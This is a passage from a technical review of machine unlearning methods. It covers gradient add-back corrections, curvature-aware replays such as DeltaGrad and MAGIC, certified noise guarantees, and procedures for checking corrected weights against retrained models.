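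| 15 | 86.2 | 68.5% | 78.8 | 65.3% |
| 20 | 11.5 | 34.7% | 27.9 | 31.2% |

At $\gamma = 5$, ResNet-18's error fell by 26% and its accuracy by 3.9 points, though most of the reduction in error came by $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 20$, the errors are very low, but the models have learned too little to be useful. The derivation's restrictions on training had already lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 16 points, so the total drop with the penalty at $\gamma = 5$ is about 20 points.

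The results for DistilBERT were much better. The penalty that cut its verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 left its accuracy almost unchanged (92.09% against 92.13%). Stronger penalties lowered accuracy to 87% and 85%.

Part of the drop in verification error may come from smaller weights. Dividing the weights of two linear classifiers by ten leaves their predictions unchanged but also divides the distance between them by ten. A penalty that keeps scores small could lower the verification error in the same way, without reducing the removed example's effect on the model's predictions. Thudi and colleagues found no consistent relation between the strength of the penalty and a score based on membership inference, which fits this explanation.

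### The benefit later in training

The reduction in error mostly fades as training continues. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, a penalty of $\gamma = 5$ lowered the error by 20% after 10 epochs but by only 4% after 30. On CIFAR-100, every penalised VGG-19 had a higher error after 50 epochs than the model without a penalty. Thudi and colleagues explain that the weights are close to their final values by then and move little with or without the penalty. The exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where $\gamma = 5$ still cut the error from 185 to 88 after 50 epochs, while accuracy fell from 76.9% to 73.6%.

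Small differences in these figures mean little. On CIFAR-10, matching models trained without a penalty have errors that differ by 5% to 15% between the weight decay and SD loss tests after 20 and 40 epochs. The fading also concerns only the movement during one late epoch, so a penalty that shortens the early part of the path could still help with a deletion request.

### Less movement does not always help the correction

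A penalty can bring the original and retrained models closer together and still make the correction worse. Take the one-weight model, which starts at 0 and trains on 4, 1 and 2. Adding a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ to the loss pulls the weight towards 0, so training ends at 0.536 instead of 0.614. Training without the 4, with the same penalty, ends at 0.28.

The uncorrected model is therefore 0.256 from the retrained one, down from 0.324. But the correction still subtracts 0.4, so its error rises from 0.076 to 0.144. The penalty has doubled the curvature, so the example's influence fades faster and the correction overshoots by more. The unlearning error also rises, from 0.006 to 0.011, because it includes the curvature.

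Thudi and colleagues recommend the SD loss only if it does not change the curvature, which it largely didn't in their image classifiers. The lower verification errors suggest that penalised models depend less on any one batch. They are weaker evidence that adding gradients back works better on those models, because the corrections in the tests were probably tiny.

### Lowering the curvature

Thudi and colleagues also tried to reduce the curvature directly, with a penalty built from $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a class, but saw no benefit. This quantity measures how curved the cross-entropy is with respect to that class's score. It shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so the penalty encourages the large gaps between scores that the SD loss discourages.

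Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) steers training towards weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, which tends to mean low curvature. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) trained ResNet-50 classifiers with SGD or versions of SAM, then removed about 5% of the training data by gradient ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set. Their score compares accuracy on the forget, retain and test data with that of a retrained model. On CIFAR-100, the average score was 81.8 after training with SGD, 84.8 with a mild adaptive version of SAM, and 72.8 with the standard version. On ImageNet, a larger dataset, all averages were between 83.0 and 84.1.

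Using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in the original training sometimes helped later removal and sometimes hurt it. Tang and Khanna found more consistent gains from using SAM during the removal. Their score also rises when accuracy on the forget set drops below the retrained model's, so a method can score higher by removing too much.

A better target may be how smoothly the final weights respond to changes in the data, because adding back a gradient works best when a small change in the data produces a proportional change in the weights. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced a test for a related property. The test trains a network three times with the same randomness, once on the original images, once with a small random change to 1,000 of them, and once with that change doubled. It then checks whether each weight moves in the same direction when the change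 is first made and when it is doubled, giving more importance to the weights that move most.

For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, standard training did poorly on this test. Wider networks, scaled-down outputs and batch normalisation placed before the activation functions all improved the result, with a small loss of accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested whether these settings make single gradient unlearning more accurate, and batch normalisation conflicts with that method's assumption that each example has its own gradient. The settings do matter for more exact calculations of an example's influence. The method of Ilyas and Engstrom requires smooth training, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that whether such calculations are valid depends on the training recipe.

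### Rehearsing the removal

*Ready2Unlearn* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) prepares a model for later removal by gradient ascent. It assumes that the developer knows which data people are likely to withdraw. Each training step simulates one step of gradient ascent on some of that data, then adjusts the actual weights so that such a step would greatly raise the loss on the withdrawn data and leave the loss on other data low.

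On two image datasets, the prepared models forgot a class faster. When their accuracy on it had fallen to 50%, models trained in other ways were still at about 75%. Duan and colleagues also tested language models with up to three billion weights, and the prepared ones reached a loss of 20 on the forget set sooner. But guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8, and a retrained model would do much better than guessing on ordinary text. A loss of 20 is therefore far above the retrained model's loss, and the method makes models overshoot that loss sooner.

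### Keeping examples in separate parts of the model

A developer can also try to confine each example's influence to a part of the model that is easy to delete. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried a simple version for language models, in which text repeated many times in the training data could change only certain neurons. Deleting those neurons removed every direct update from that text but still harmed the model, because the other neurons had adapted to them during training. Single gradient unlearning leaves the same indirect effect behind. For a small linear network, Ghosal and colleagues proved that deleting the neurons does not give the model that training without the text would have produced.

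Their improved version trains a shared set of neurons on all text and gives each repeated passage some extra neurons of its own. Details specific to a passage tend to build up in its own neurons, because training on other text keeps overwriting them in the shared ones. In models of up to 1.7 billion weights, deleting the extra neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen passages. Performance on other text matched that of standard training. The shared neurons had probably memorised some of the repeated text too, since part of the gap remained.

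Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, moved this information outside the network. Their image classifier has a memory with one learned entry for each training image, and it classifies a new image using both the image itself and the entries for the most similar training images. During training, the algorithm randomly hides either the image or the memory entry, so the model learns to use both. Removing a training image means deleting its entry, which requires no gradient calculation and doesn't change the weights.

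In tests by Laguna and colleagues, this approach outperformed methods that edit a finished model. But the network's shared weights were also trained on the deleted image, and removing its entry leaves them unchanged. They offer no formal guarantee that these weights are free of the image's influence, and use membership inference to look for any that remains.

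## Restoring the terms that the shortcut drops

Single gradient unlearning ignores how the removed example changed the later training steps. Several methods estimate and correct for that effect. They start from the same formula, which takes about as much computation to apply as retraining, so much of their design goes into avoiding that computation.

### How a skipped step carries forward

Write $d_i = w'_i - w_i$ for the gap between the fixed-order retraining run, which skips $x^*$, and the original run. If $x^*$ comes up once, at step $s$, the runs are identical until then. At step $s$ only the original run moves by the example's scaled gradient, which opens a gap of

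$$d_{s+1} = \frac{\eta}{b} \nabla \ell(x^*; w_s)$$

From then on both runs use the same batches but compute the gradients at different weights:

$$d_{i+1} = d_i - \eta \big[ \nabla L_i(w'_i) - \nabla L_i(w_i) \big]$$

A first-order Taylor expansion turns the bracket into $H_i d_i$. Here $H_i$ is the Hessian of batch $i$ at $w_i$, the weights the original run had reached by that step, whereas the earlier derivation took every Hessian at $w_0$. With $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, each later step multiplies the gap by $I - \eta H_i$. By the end of training,

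$$w'_t - w_t \approx (I - \eta H_{t-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{s+1}) \, \frac{\eta}{b} \nabla \ell(x^*; w_s)$$

If the example comes up $m$ times, there is one such term for each appearance, and the terms add up. (When $x^*$ comes up again, the second run's batch lacks it, so strictly that step's Hessian should leave it out too. This matters little unless the batches are tiny.)

If we replace every matrix with the identity, we are left with the sum of the example's scaled gradients at the steps that used the example. If we then replace each of those gradients with the gradient at $w_0$, the sum becomes $\frac{\eta m}{b} \nabla \ell(x^*; w_0)$, which is the add-back rule. In the one-weight model, each matrix is the number 0.9.

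This expansion follows the original run instead of staying around $w_0$, so the weights can move far from $w_0$ as long as the two runs stay close to each other. That is plausible when removing one photograph out of 50,000, but less so when removing a tenth of the data.

### Shrinking, growing and turning

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the Hessian stays fixed, with eigenvalues 5, 0 and $-1$. Each step multiplies the gap by 0.5 along the first eigenvector, by 1 along the second and by 1.1 along the third. If the gap starts with length 1 in each direction, its lengths after 20 steps are about 0.000001, 1 and 6.7. Its overall length has grown about fourfold, and its direction has turned by 49 degrees. Even the best rescaling of the original gradient would leave an error about three quarters as long as the final gap.

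Where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, the factor is below $-1$, so the gap changes sign at every step and grows. Cohen and colleagues found that full-dataset training tends to settle near this threshold. The factor there is close to $-1$, so whether a correction should add or subtract that part of the gradient depends on whether the number of remaining steps is even or odd. In a real network, the eigenvectors also change from step to step, so the matrices mix the directions and must be multiplied in order.

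### Why the full formula saves nothing by itself

The formula needs a Hessian-vector product for every step after the example was first used, and each product takes at least as much work as a gradient. If a developer waits for a deletion request before carrying the gap forward through those steps, the calculation takes about as much work as retraining and gives only an approximate result.

There is a saving if the developer wants to know about one output of the model, such as the loss on a test photograph, and not about all the weights. Let $u$ be the gradient of that output at the final weights. The predicted change in the output is the inner product of $u$ with the final gap. Because Hessians are symmetric, one can apply the matrices to $u$ in reverse order and get the same number:

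$$u \cdot \big( Z_{t-1} \cdots Z_{s+1}\, g \big) = \big( Z_{s+1} \cdots Z_{t-1}\, u \big) \cdot g, \qquad Z_i = I - \eta H_i$$

The right-hand side applies the matrices to $u$, which doesn't depend on the removed example, so a single backward pass through training gives the effect on that one output of removing each training example individually. A forward pass gives the effect of one removal on every output.

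### Tracing one output backwards

Hara and colleagues used the backward pass to find harmful training data, in a method called SGD-influence. During training, the method saves the weights, the learning rate and the list of examples at each step. It then goes through the steps in reverse. At each step, it takes the inner product of $u$ with each batch example's scaled gradient, adds the result to that example's score, and updates $u$ to $u - \eta H_i u$. The total computation is of the same order as training.

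To check the scores, they trained models on 200 examples at a time and retrained without each example in turn. They compared the true and predicted rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For logistic regression, tau was between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets. For a small neural network, it was 0.75 on census records but 0.45 on both news posts and handwritten digits. On the news posts, only about eight of the 20 examples that the method picked were among the network's 20 most influential.

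SGD-influence did better in every case than influence functions, an older method that multiplies the example's gradient at the final weights by the inverse of the Hessian. The two are closely related. If training has settled at a minimum and uses all $n$ examples at every step, the gradient $g$ and the Hessian $H$ stop changing, and the terms from successive steps form a geometric series:

$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I - \eta H)^k g = \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g$$

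For the series to converge, the loss must curve upwards in every direction and the learning rate must be small enough. Networks rarely meet the first condition, and Hara and colleagues had to add a constant to the Hessian to make the older method work on their networks.

Their error bounds support the estimate less strongly than the experiments do. For strongly convex losses, the bound on the estimate's error is at least 1.4 times their bound on the gap between the two runs, so it doesn't show that the estimate is better than leaving the model uncorrected. For other losses, with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

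For cleaning data, versions that store less work about as well. Hara and colleagues got similar improvements in accuracy when they retraced only the last of 20 epochs. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira, 2021) also used the final weights for every step of that epoch, which cut the stored data for a digit classifier from 1.9 GB to 1.2 MB. But cleaning data requires only a rough ranking of the examples. To correct the weights, a method also needs the size and direction of each example's effect, and one that retraces a single epoch leaves out 19 of the example's 20 appearances.

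### Replaying training from cached gradients

A forward calculation can produce new weights, if the work per step comes down. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) reruns training without the removed examples but estimates most of the gradients. During the original run it saves the weights $w_i$ and the average gradient $\nabla F(w_i)$ at every step. In the rerun, with weights $\tilde{w}_i$, it estimates the gradient on the full data as

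$$\nabla F(\tilde{w}_i) \approx \nabla F(w_i) + B_i (\tilde{w}_i - w_i)$$

and then subtracts the gradients of the removed examples, which it computes directly because there are few of them.

The matrix $B_i$ approximates the Hessian. DeltaGrad computes it with L-BFGS, a standard way of estimating curvature from past steps. Every few steps, DeltaGrad computes the full gradient exactly and measures how much a known gap in the weights changed it. The two most recent measurements are enough to estimate the effect of the next gap. The exact steps also stop errors from building up over the whole run.

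Wu and colleagues compared the results with models retrained from scratch. They also included the uncorrected model in the comparison, which the tests of unlearning error did not do. The table shows distances from the retrained weights for logistic regression after 100 successive deletions.

| Dataset | Uncorrected model | DeltaGrad | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.0050 | 0.00014 | 2.5 |
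| Covtype (forest cover) | 0.0070 | 0.00002 | 2 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.000025 | 0.0000017 | 1.8 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.0119 | 0.0000035 | 6.5 |

The corrected weights are 15 to 3,400 times closer to the retrained weights than the uncorrected ones are. This is the best evidence that keeping the curvature terms works, but it comes from logistic regression with a penalty on the weights. This is the easiest kind of model because it is strongly convex, so every factor shrinks the gap.

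On a network with one hidden layer of 300 units, the speed-up fell to 1.4. DeltaGrad computed exact gradients for the first quarter of training, at every second step after that, and wherever the loss was not locally convex. Even if the estimated steps had taken no time, DeltaGrad couldn't have run more than 1.6 times as fast as retraining on this schedule. For larger networks such as ResNet, Wu and colleagues kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only the last one.

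The theory has similar limits. For strongly convex losses and full-dataset steps, the uncorrected model's error shrinks in proportion to the fraction of data removed, and DeltaGrad's error shrinks faster. With mini-batches of size $b$, the error bound has an extra term, $b^{-1/4}$, that stays the same however few examples are removed. For $b = 32$ this term is 0.42, while one photograph in 50,000 is a fraction of 0.00002. The mini-batch experiments used batches of more than 10,000 examples. DeltaGrad also has to store a gradient with the weights at each step, which would double the 344 GB record that amnesiac unlearning needs for ResNet-18.

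### One correction vector per example

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, do the forward calculation before anyone asks for a deletion. After training, they apply the product formula to every training example and store the resulting vector for each one. To delete one or more examples, the developer adds their vectors to the weights. The method is "Hessian-free" in the sense that it never writes out a Hessian, though it still uses Hessian-vector products.

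Deleting an example takes almost no time, but the computation needed beforehand grows with the square of the number of training examples, as it would if the developer retrained the model once without each example. Storing a vector for each CIFAR-10 training image would take 2.2 TB for ResNet-18.

In one experiment, Qiao and colleagues deleted 20% of the training images, one at a time, from a small digit classifier with 21,840 weights. The reported storage implies a training set of about a thousand images. The deletions took 0.027 seconds in total, about 25,800 times faster than retraining. That ratio implies about 690 seconds of retraining, while the preparation took 534 seconds. Overall, the method saved less than a quarter of the time, and if people had asked to delete fewer than about 15% of the images, retraining would have been quicker. The method suits an operator who has to respond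 to requests immediately and can do the computation beforehand.

The correction vectors are derived from personal data. Qiao and colleagues suggest letting each user keep the vector for their own data and submit it with the deletion request.

### Adding noise for a formal guarantee

The corrected weights still differ slightly from the retrained ones. A developer can hide the difference by adding random noise to every weight, and this can provide the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee that defines approximate unlearning. Let $\Delta$ be an upper bound on the verification error. Qiao and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of

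$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The guarantee compares the result with a retrained model that has had the same kind of noise added.

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of $3.8\Delta$. Over 21,840 weights, this adds up to a random displacement about 560 times as long as $\Delta$, and over ResNet-18's 11 million weights, about 12,500 times as long. The noise therefore moves the model much further from the retrained weights than it was after the correction. An accurate correction is still valuable because it allows less noise. The formula does not depend on how the correction works, so even the uncorrected model could have this guarantee, given enough noise and a proven bound on its distance from the retrained weights.

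Proving the bound is the hard part, since the developer has to know $\Delta$ without retraining. The proof by Qiao and colleagues assumes the following:

- The original and retrained runs share their starting weights and batches.
- The loss has continuous second derivatives, and its gradients stay below some limit.
- The learning rate shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

Their bound is proportional to the number of deleted examples and to $\rho^t$, where $\rho$ is the largest factor by which any step can stretch the gap. For a strongly convex loss and a small learning rate, $\rho$ is below 1. Qiao and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers non-convex losses, but any direction of negative curvature makes $\rho$ larger than 1. If $\rho$ were 1.001, the bound would grow by a factor of about 2,500 over 7,812 steps, and the noise would have to grow in proportion.

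The assumption about the learning rate causes a problem even in the convex case. As the learning rate approaches zero, each step leaves the gap almost unchanged, so the stretching factor approaches 1. This means that a single $\rho$ covering every step can't stay well below 1 in a long run, which casts doubt on the claim that the error shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset.

In the experiments, logistic regression had a meaningful guarantee, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, and lost only 0.25 points of accuracy compared with retraining. The convolutional network lost 2.25 points with $\varepsilon = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which is effectively no guarantee because an outcome can be $e^{100}$ (about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$) times as likely under one procedure as under the other.

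### Differentiating exactly through training

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, returns to the backward pass. Give each training example $j$ a data weight $c_j$ that multiplies its loss, so that 1 means normal training and 0 means leaving the example out. A chosen output of the final model, $f$, is then a function of all the data weights. MAGIC calculates its derivative with respect to each of them at $c = 1$ and predicts the output after removing a forget set $F$ by extending the straight line:

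$$f(\text{without } F) \approx f(\text{all data}) - \sum_{j \in F} \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}$$

The derivative is exact, but the prediction isn't, because removing an example changes its data weight all the way from 1 to 0.

For plain SGD, differentiating the training steps gives the same product of matrices as SGD-influence. MAGIC's calculation also covers momentum and Adam, by treating their running averages as part of the state that each step updates. It also needs much less storage because it uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. A backward pass needs the weights from every step in reverse order, but REPLAY saves only a few of them and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. It divides the run into $k$ segments, saves the state at the start of each, and divides each segment in the same way when the backward pass reaches it.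 With $k = 20$, a run of 7,812 steps needs about 60 saved states and about three extra passes through training. For ResNet-18 with plain SGD, the saved states take 2.6 GB, compared with 344 GB for saving the weights at every step.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. For each test example, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss across the subsets, then averaged the correlations. The average was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-weight language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also about the right size, while those of the earlier methods needed rescaling.

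These results depend on three conditions. The first is that the randomness is fixed, as in the definition of verification error. Predicting how a newly seeded model would behave on average requires repeating the calculation for several seeds.

The second is smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data weights must change the derivative only slightly. When *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the derivatives were often infinite, which can happen when many stretching matrices are multiplied together. Changes to the network that make training smoother may therefore explain much of the difference between MAGIC's 0.96 and the 0.45 that SGD-influence reached on small networks with essentially the same derivative. But the two tests also used different measures, and SGD-influence had to rank single examples. Ilyas and Engstrom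 found that when training isn't smooth, it can be enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The predictions then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps.

The third condition is that MAGIC only predicts chosen outputs and does not produce new weights. Each output needs its own backward pass, which in practice takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. But one pass covers every possible forget set, so a developer who cares about a single output can reuse it for all later questions about the original model.

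### When effects do not add up

The predictions become less accurate as the forget set grows. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) later tested MAGIC in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Its correlation for ResNet-9 was 0.91 after removing 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.78 after removing 5%. For a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on short stories, the correlation stayed above 0.99 for both forget-set sizes. These conditions favoured a first-order method because the fine-tuning started from a trained model and used only 2,048 examples.

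Every method in this section except DeltaGrad adds up the separate effects of the removed examples. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects that this fails for groups of closely related examples, which random subsets rarely contain. Suppose the training set has two copies of a cat photograph labelled "chair". Removing only one copy changes little, because the model can still learn the wrong label from the other. Adding the two small effects predicts a small change, but removing both copies may make the model answer "cat". Deletion requests often involve related data, such as all the photographs of one person.

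Gunn therefore keeps the higher-order terms, which describe how removing one example changes the effect of removing another. A table of all pairs among 50,000 examples would have over a billion entries, so the method stores a random summary. It runs training while tracking how the model's weights respond, to first, second and higher order, when the weights on the training examples change along one random direction. Combining many such runs gives an estimate for any small forget set. For a prediction error of $\epsilon$, the computation and storage are about $1/\epsilon^2$ times those of ordinary training, ignoring logarithmic factors, so an error of 0.1 takes roughly 100 times as much. Unlike with first-order methods, more computation makes the predictions more accurate. The proof requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, a property Gunn calls stability and has checked only in small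 experiments on microgpt, a tiny language model.

### From predicted outputs to a new model

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning the model to match a prediction of how the retrained model would behave. This is meant to solve a problem with gradient ascent, where the developer doesn't know what loss the retrained model would have on each example and so can't tell when to stop. The loss on some examples overshoots while the loss on others has barely changed.

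Their method, datamodel matching, first estimates $\beta_i(x)$, the effect of having training example $i$ in the data on the model's output for input $x$. The predicted output of the retrained model is

$$h(x) = f(x; w_t) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x)$$

where $f(x; w_t)$ is the current model's output. The method then fine-tunes the current model to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and $h(x)$, on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. Once the outputs match, there is nothing left to push the model further, so it rarely overshoots.

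Georgiev and colleagues first tried this with the real outputs of retrained image classifiers. Fine-tuning came close to the retrained models with less than 5% of the computation of retraining. A sample of about 4% of the training data was enough for the fine-tuned model to also match them on retained images outside the sample. Training a new model and stopping early took over 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. Predicted outputs worked nearly as well as real ones. The largest remaining errors were on a minority of retained images, perhaps because fine-tuning undid some of the original overfitting.

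The 5% figure doesn't include the computation needed to estimate the effects. Georgiev and colleagues estimated them by training between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random subsets and fitting a linear regression, and they argue that many deletion requests can use the same estimates. An estimator that took a thousandth of the computation gave worse but still useful results. They also found that estimating only each example's effect on the model's output for that example worked for random forget sets but not for sets of related images, where removing one image also changes the output for the others.

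Matching the retrained model's outputs is a different goal from achieving a small verification error, because two networks can give the same answers with different weights. This method could therefore succeed even if the new weights are far from the retrained ones. The outputs may be what matters to a person whose data the model memorised, but agreement on a sample of inputs doesn't rule out traces of the data elsewhere.

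MAGIC's predictions are more accurate than those of the fast estimators, and Ilyas and Engstrom mention unlearning as a possible use. The obstacle is the number of outputs, because each target takes three to five training runs. For a forget set of 500 CIFAR-10 images and a retain sample of 2,000, with ten class scores per image, fine-tuning needs 25,000 targets, which would take at least 75,000 training runs.

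### Sharing backward passes between outputs

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues found a way to use fewer backward passes. Differentiation is linear, so a pass that starts from a weighted mix of several outputs' gradients returns the same mix of their influence scores. If the scores for different outputs resemble each other, a few well-chosen mixes contain much of the information about all of them. The method estimates each output's scores as the closest combination of the measured mixes. It also needs one forward pass per mix to measure how strongly each output is related to that mix.

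They proposed two ways to choose the mixes. MAGE aims to recover the whole table of scores with the smallest total error, and SPELL aims to predict the results of retraining. The table shows the average correlation between SPELL's predictions and actual retraining for 500 outputs, after removing a random 1% of the data.

| Backward passes | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Language model, short stories |
|---|---|---|
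| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL uses a fifth as many backward passes as MAGIC and reaches about half its correlation. Measuring 100 of the outputs separately and estimating the rest from them gives 0.34 and 0.41, so mixing helps. After 100 passes, MAGE recovers the table of scores for ResNet-9 with a relative error of only 16%, but its correlation with retraining is 0.34. The correlation can be low when the error is small because it counts every output equally, while the error mostly reflects the few outputs with the largest scores.

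SPELL reduces the computation needed to estimate roughly which training examples affect many different outputs. It looks much less promising as a source of fine-tuning targets, because it loses most of MAGIC's accuracy advantage at these budgets. A developer who has only one forget set to remove doesn't need the table. A single forward pass gives the first-order change in every weight, and therefore in every output, but it takes about as much computation as a training run, which is enough to retrain the model without those examples.

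## Checking the result against a retrained model

To find out whether a correction works, a researcher has to retrain at least one model of the same kind without the example. To interpret the verification error, the researcher also needs to know how far the uncorrected model was from the retrained one, and how far apart two runs end up when they differ only by numerical noise.

### The checking procedure

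1. Train the model, and keep the starting weights, the order of the mini-batches and the final weights $w_t$.
2. Apply the correction to get $w''$.
3. Train again from the same starting weights on the same mini-batches, skipping the example wherever it comes up and keeping the divisor $b$. This gives $w'$.
4. Repeat the original run several times without changing anything, and measure the typical distance $r$ between the final weights.
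5. Compare the verification error, $v = \lVert w'' - w' \rVert_2$, with the uncorrected model's distance, $v_0 = \lVert w_t - w' \rVert_2$.

The correction counts as an improvement only if $v_0 - v$ is larger than $r$. If $v_0$ is 0.50, $v$ is 0.45 and $r$ is 0.30, the correction has brought the weights 0.05 closer to the retrained model, but rerunning the training moves them by 0.30, so the result could easily be luck. This rule is strict, because the same noise enters both distances and partly cancels in the subtraction. With enough compute, a researcher can run the whole comparison ten times and see whether $v_0 - v$ is reliably above zero.

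Write $u = w'' - w_t$ for the correction itself. Squaring the two distances shows that the correction helps exactly when

$$u \cdot (w' - w_t) > \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert u \rVert_2^2$$

If the left side is negative, the correction points away from the retrained model. If it is positive but too small, a shorter correction in the same direction would have helped.

The improvement cannot exceed the length of the correction $u$, so a correction shorter than $r$ cannot pass the strict test. The tiny corrections in the DistilBERT experiment may well have been too short to pass.

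Thudi and colleagues report the corrected model's distance from the retrained one, but not the uncorrected model's distance from it or the distance between repeated runs. They acknowledge that training twice from the same initial weights with the same batch order gives significantly different final weights. Without the two missing distances, their results can't show whether single gradient unlearning brings a model closer to the retrained one.

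### How far apart identical runs land

Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Graphics processors (GPUs) often choose the order while the program runs. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the effect on single training steps by reloading saved weights and repeating the step on the same batch. For a small digit classifier, the new weights differed by about $10^{-8}$ on the same GPU and $10^{-7}$ on a different model of GPU. With a less precise number format that many developers use to speed up training, the largest difference for any network was $6 \times 10^{-4}$.

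Over thousands of steps, these differences can become large. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers repeatedly. The standard deviation of their test accuracy was 0.027 when the random seeds varied and 0.02 when they stayed the same. Fixing the seeds, and with them the starting weights and batch order, removed only about a quarter of the spread.

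A researcher can remove this noise with deterministic settings, which gave Suliman and colleagues exactly the same weights again on the same hardware and software. But $r$ is then zero, so any correction that brings the weights closer to the retrained model's would pass the test, however sensitive the training run is to tiny changes. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) suggests a better baseline. In its experiments, changing one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows produced about as much variation between trained models as changing the seeds did. With deterministic software, a researcher can estimate $r$ by making such a change before each repeat.

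### How quickly nearly identical runs diverge

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues studied this sensitivity in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025). They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen point in training, changed one copy slightly, and finished training both with identical batches and no hardware noise. One kind of change imitated an extra training step on a random batch, which is close to the reverse of skipping a batch.

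They measured how far apart the two networks' final weights were and the loss barrier between them, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line from one network to the other. A high barrier means the two networks have settled in different low-loss regions. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause a high barrier.

The final distance hardly depended on the size of the initial change. If skipping an example has the same effect as changing one weight very slightly, most of the gap between the original and retrained models has little to do with the example, and adding back its gradient can't close the gap.

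The timing of the change matters a lot. Kwok and colleagues found that the same small changes caused much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training, and that after the halfway point only very large changes caused any barrier. In a run of 7,812 steps over five epochs, the first 0.5% is 39 steps, which cover only about 2.5% of the training images. A fair test should therefore remove examples that first appear at different times. When Thudi and colleagues started from random weights, they removed the first batch, which is the best case for the gradient at the starting weights but the worst case for predicting what happens afterwards.

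Kwok and colleagues reduced the instability with several settings, including larger batches, a longer initial period of low learning rates, and a shallower, wider network. No setting they tried removed it at the start of training. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, which is another reason to expect single gradient unlearning to work better on brief fine-tuning. The distance didn't grow exponentially, so the exponential bounds for non-convex losses may be far above the actual drift.

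### What closeness in weights implies

For a fixed input, a network's output changes continuously with its weights, so the difference between the corrected and retrained models' outputs goes to zero as the verification error $v$ does. Thudi and colleagues also bound this difference near the retrained weights. On an input $x$, it is at most $K_x v$, where $K_x$ measures how sensitive the output is to the weights. For a finite dataset, the largest $K_x$ gives a bound that holds for every input in the dataset.

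This bound is useful only if $K_x$ is known, and $K_x$ can be very large in a deep network. Two corrections with the same verification error can also change the outputs by very different amounts, depending on which weights they get wrong.

The reverse doesn't hold, since distant weights can give identical outputs. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden ReLU units, whose output is

$$3 \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

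The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second has $-1$ and 1. Swapping the units turns the weight vector $(1, 3, -1, 1)$ into $(-1, 1, 1, 3)$. The distance between the two vectors is 4, but the output is the same for every $x$.

Swapped units are probably not the main reason runs from the same start end far apart. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, but this did not lower the barriers. They can't rule out that a better matching exists, but the result suggests that the networks compute different functions. A large verification error in the fixed-order test therefore deserves attention, and comparing the outputs on the forget, retain and test data shows whether it matters in practice.

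### From one batch order to all of them

The check uses one ordering of the data, while the formal definitions of unlearning concern the whole distribution of models. Thudi and colleagues connect the two with a lemma and a corollary.

The analysis covers training for $m$ epochs from fixed starting weights, one example at a time, with a new random order in each epoch. Let $I$ be the order of examples across all epochs. Training in this order would end at weights $w_I$ without numerical noise, but the actual run ends at $w_I$ plus random noise. Removing $x^*$ from $I$ gives the order $I'$ for the retrained model. Let $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ be the probability densities of the final weights for the original, retrained and corrected models, averaged over all orders. Let $L$ be a limit on how steeply the noise density can rise or fall.

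Lemma 1 states that at every point $w$ in weight space,

$$|p(w) - p'(w)| \le L\,d$$

where $d$ is the average distance between $w_I$ and $w_{I'}$. Corollary 1 states that after the correction,

$$|p''(w) - p'(w)| \le L\,\bar{v}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average verification error, leaving out the noise.

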